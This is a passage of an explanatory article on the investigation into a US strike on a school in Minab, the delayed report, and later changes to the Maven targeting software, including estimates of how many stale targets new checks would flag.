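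An officer from outside Central Command submitted the investigation's findings in April. The command kept them for further study, saying the failures went back many years, and let only a few officers see the interviews with those involved. Cohen's sources thought the interviews could have helped other commanders avoid similar mistakes while the bombing continued. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg story that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the investigation report until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest. The report had still not been published when that date passed. By then Cooper had told Congress that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, while Trump said he doubted that anyone could establish what had happened.

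### Changes since the strike

Central Command has already changed its targeting. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting in September, says the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building serves civilian purposes. Staff also use more public information, and the command has strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

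These changes would probably have helped at Minab. Public maps and websites are independent of the old database, and the school was easy to find. The extra work also looks manageable. At the decay rate assumed in the stale-record example, about 68 of 1,000 targets would be out of date after seven years. If the new software flagged 90% of those and 5% of the correct ones, analysts would have about 108 flags to examine. At half an hour each, seven people could finish in a working day. The software would miss about seven outdated targets.

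Some targets will be much harder to check than a school with a website. Many clinics and workshops have no online presence, and reviewers might wrongly take this to mean that a building is military. An enemy could also create a false business listing for a command post. Extra checking should therefore reduce errors most where civilian use is public, and less in poor or heavily censored places.

The changes do not remove two of the causes. Maven cannot correct the authoritative database, so someone still has to update each entry there. Otherwise, a target that one analyst removes from a strike plan could reappear in the next plan because its record is unchanged, or reach another headquarters that does not see the flag.

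Commanders could also override warnings. Flags from Maven would have made little difference in February if officers had treated them as they treated the warnings from MIDB and MARS. A stricter rule would keep any target with an unresolved warning off the strike list until a named officer had compared it with a recent image. The rule would slow the opening of a war, and commanders might want an exception for a missile launcher about to fire, but a building that the database had listed as a naval facility for more than a decade would not have needed one.
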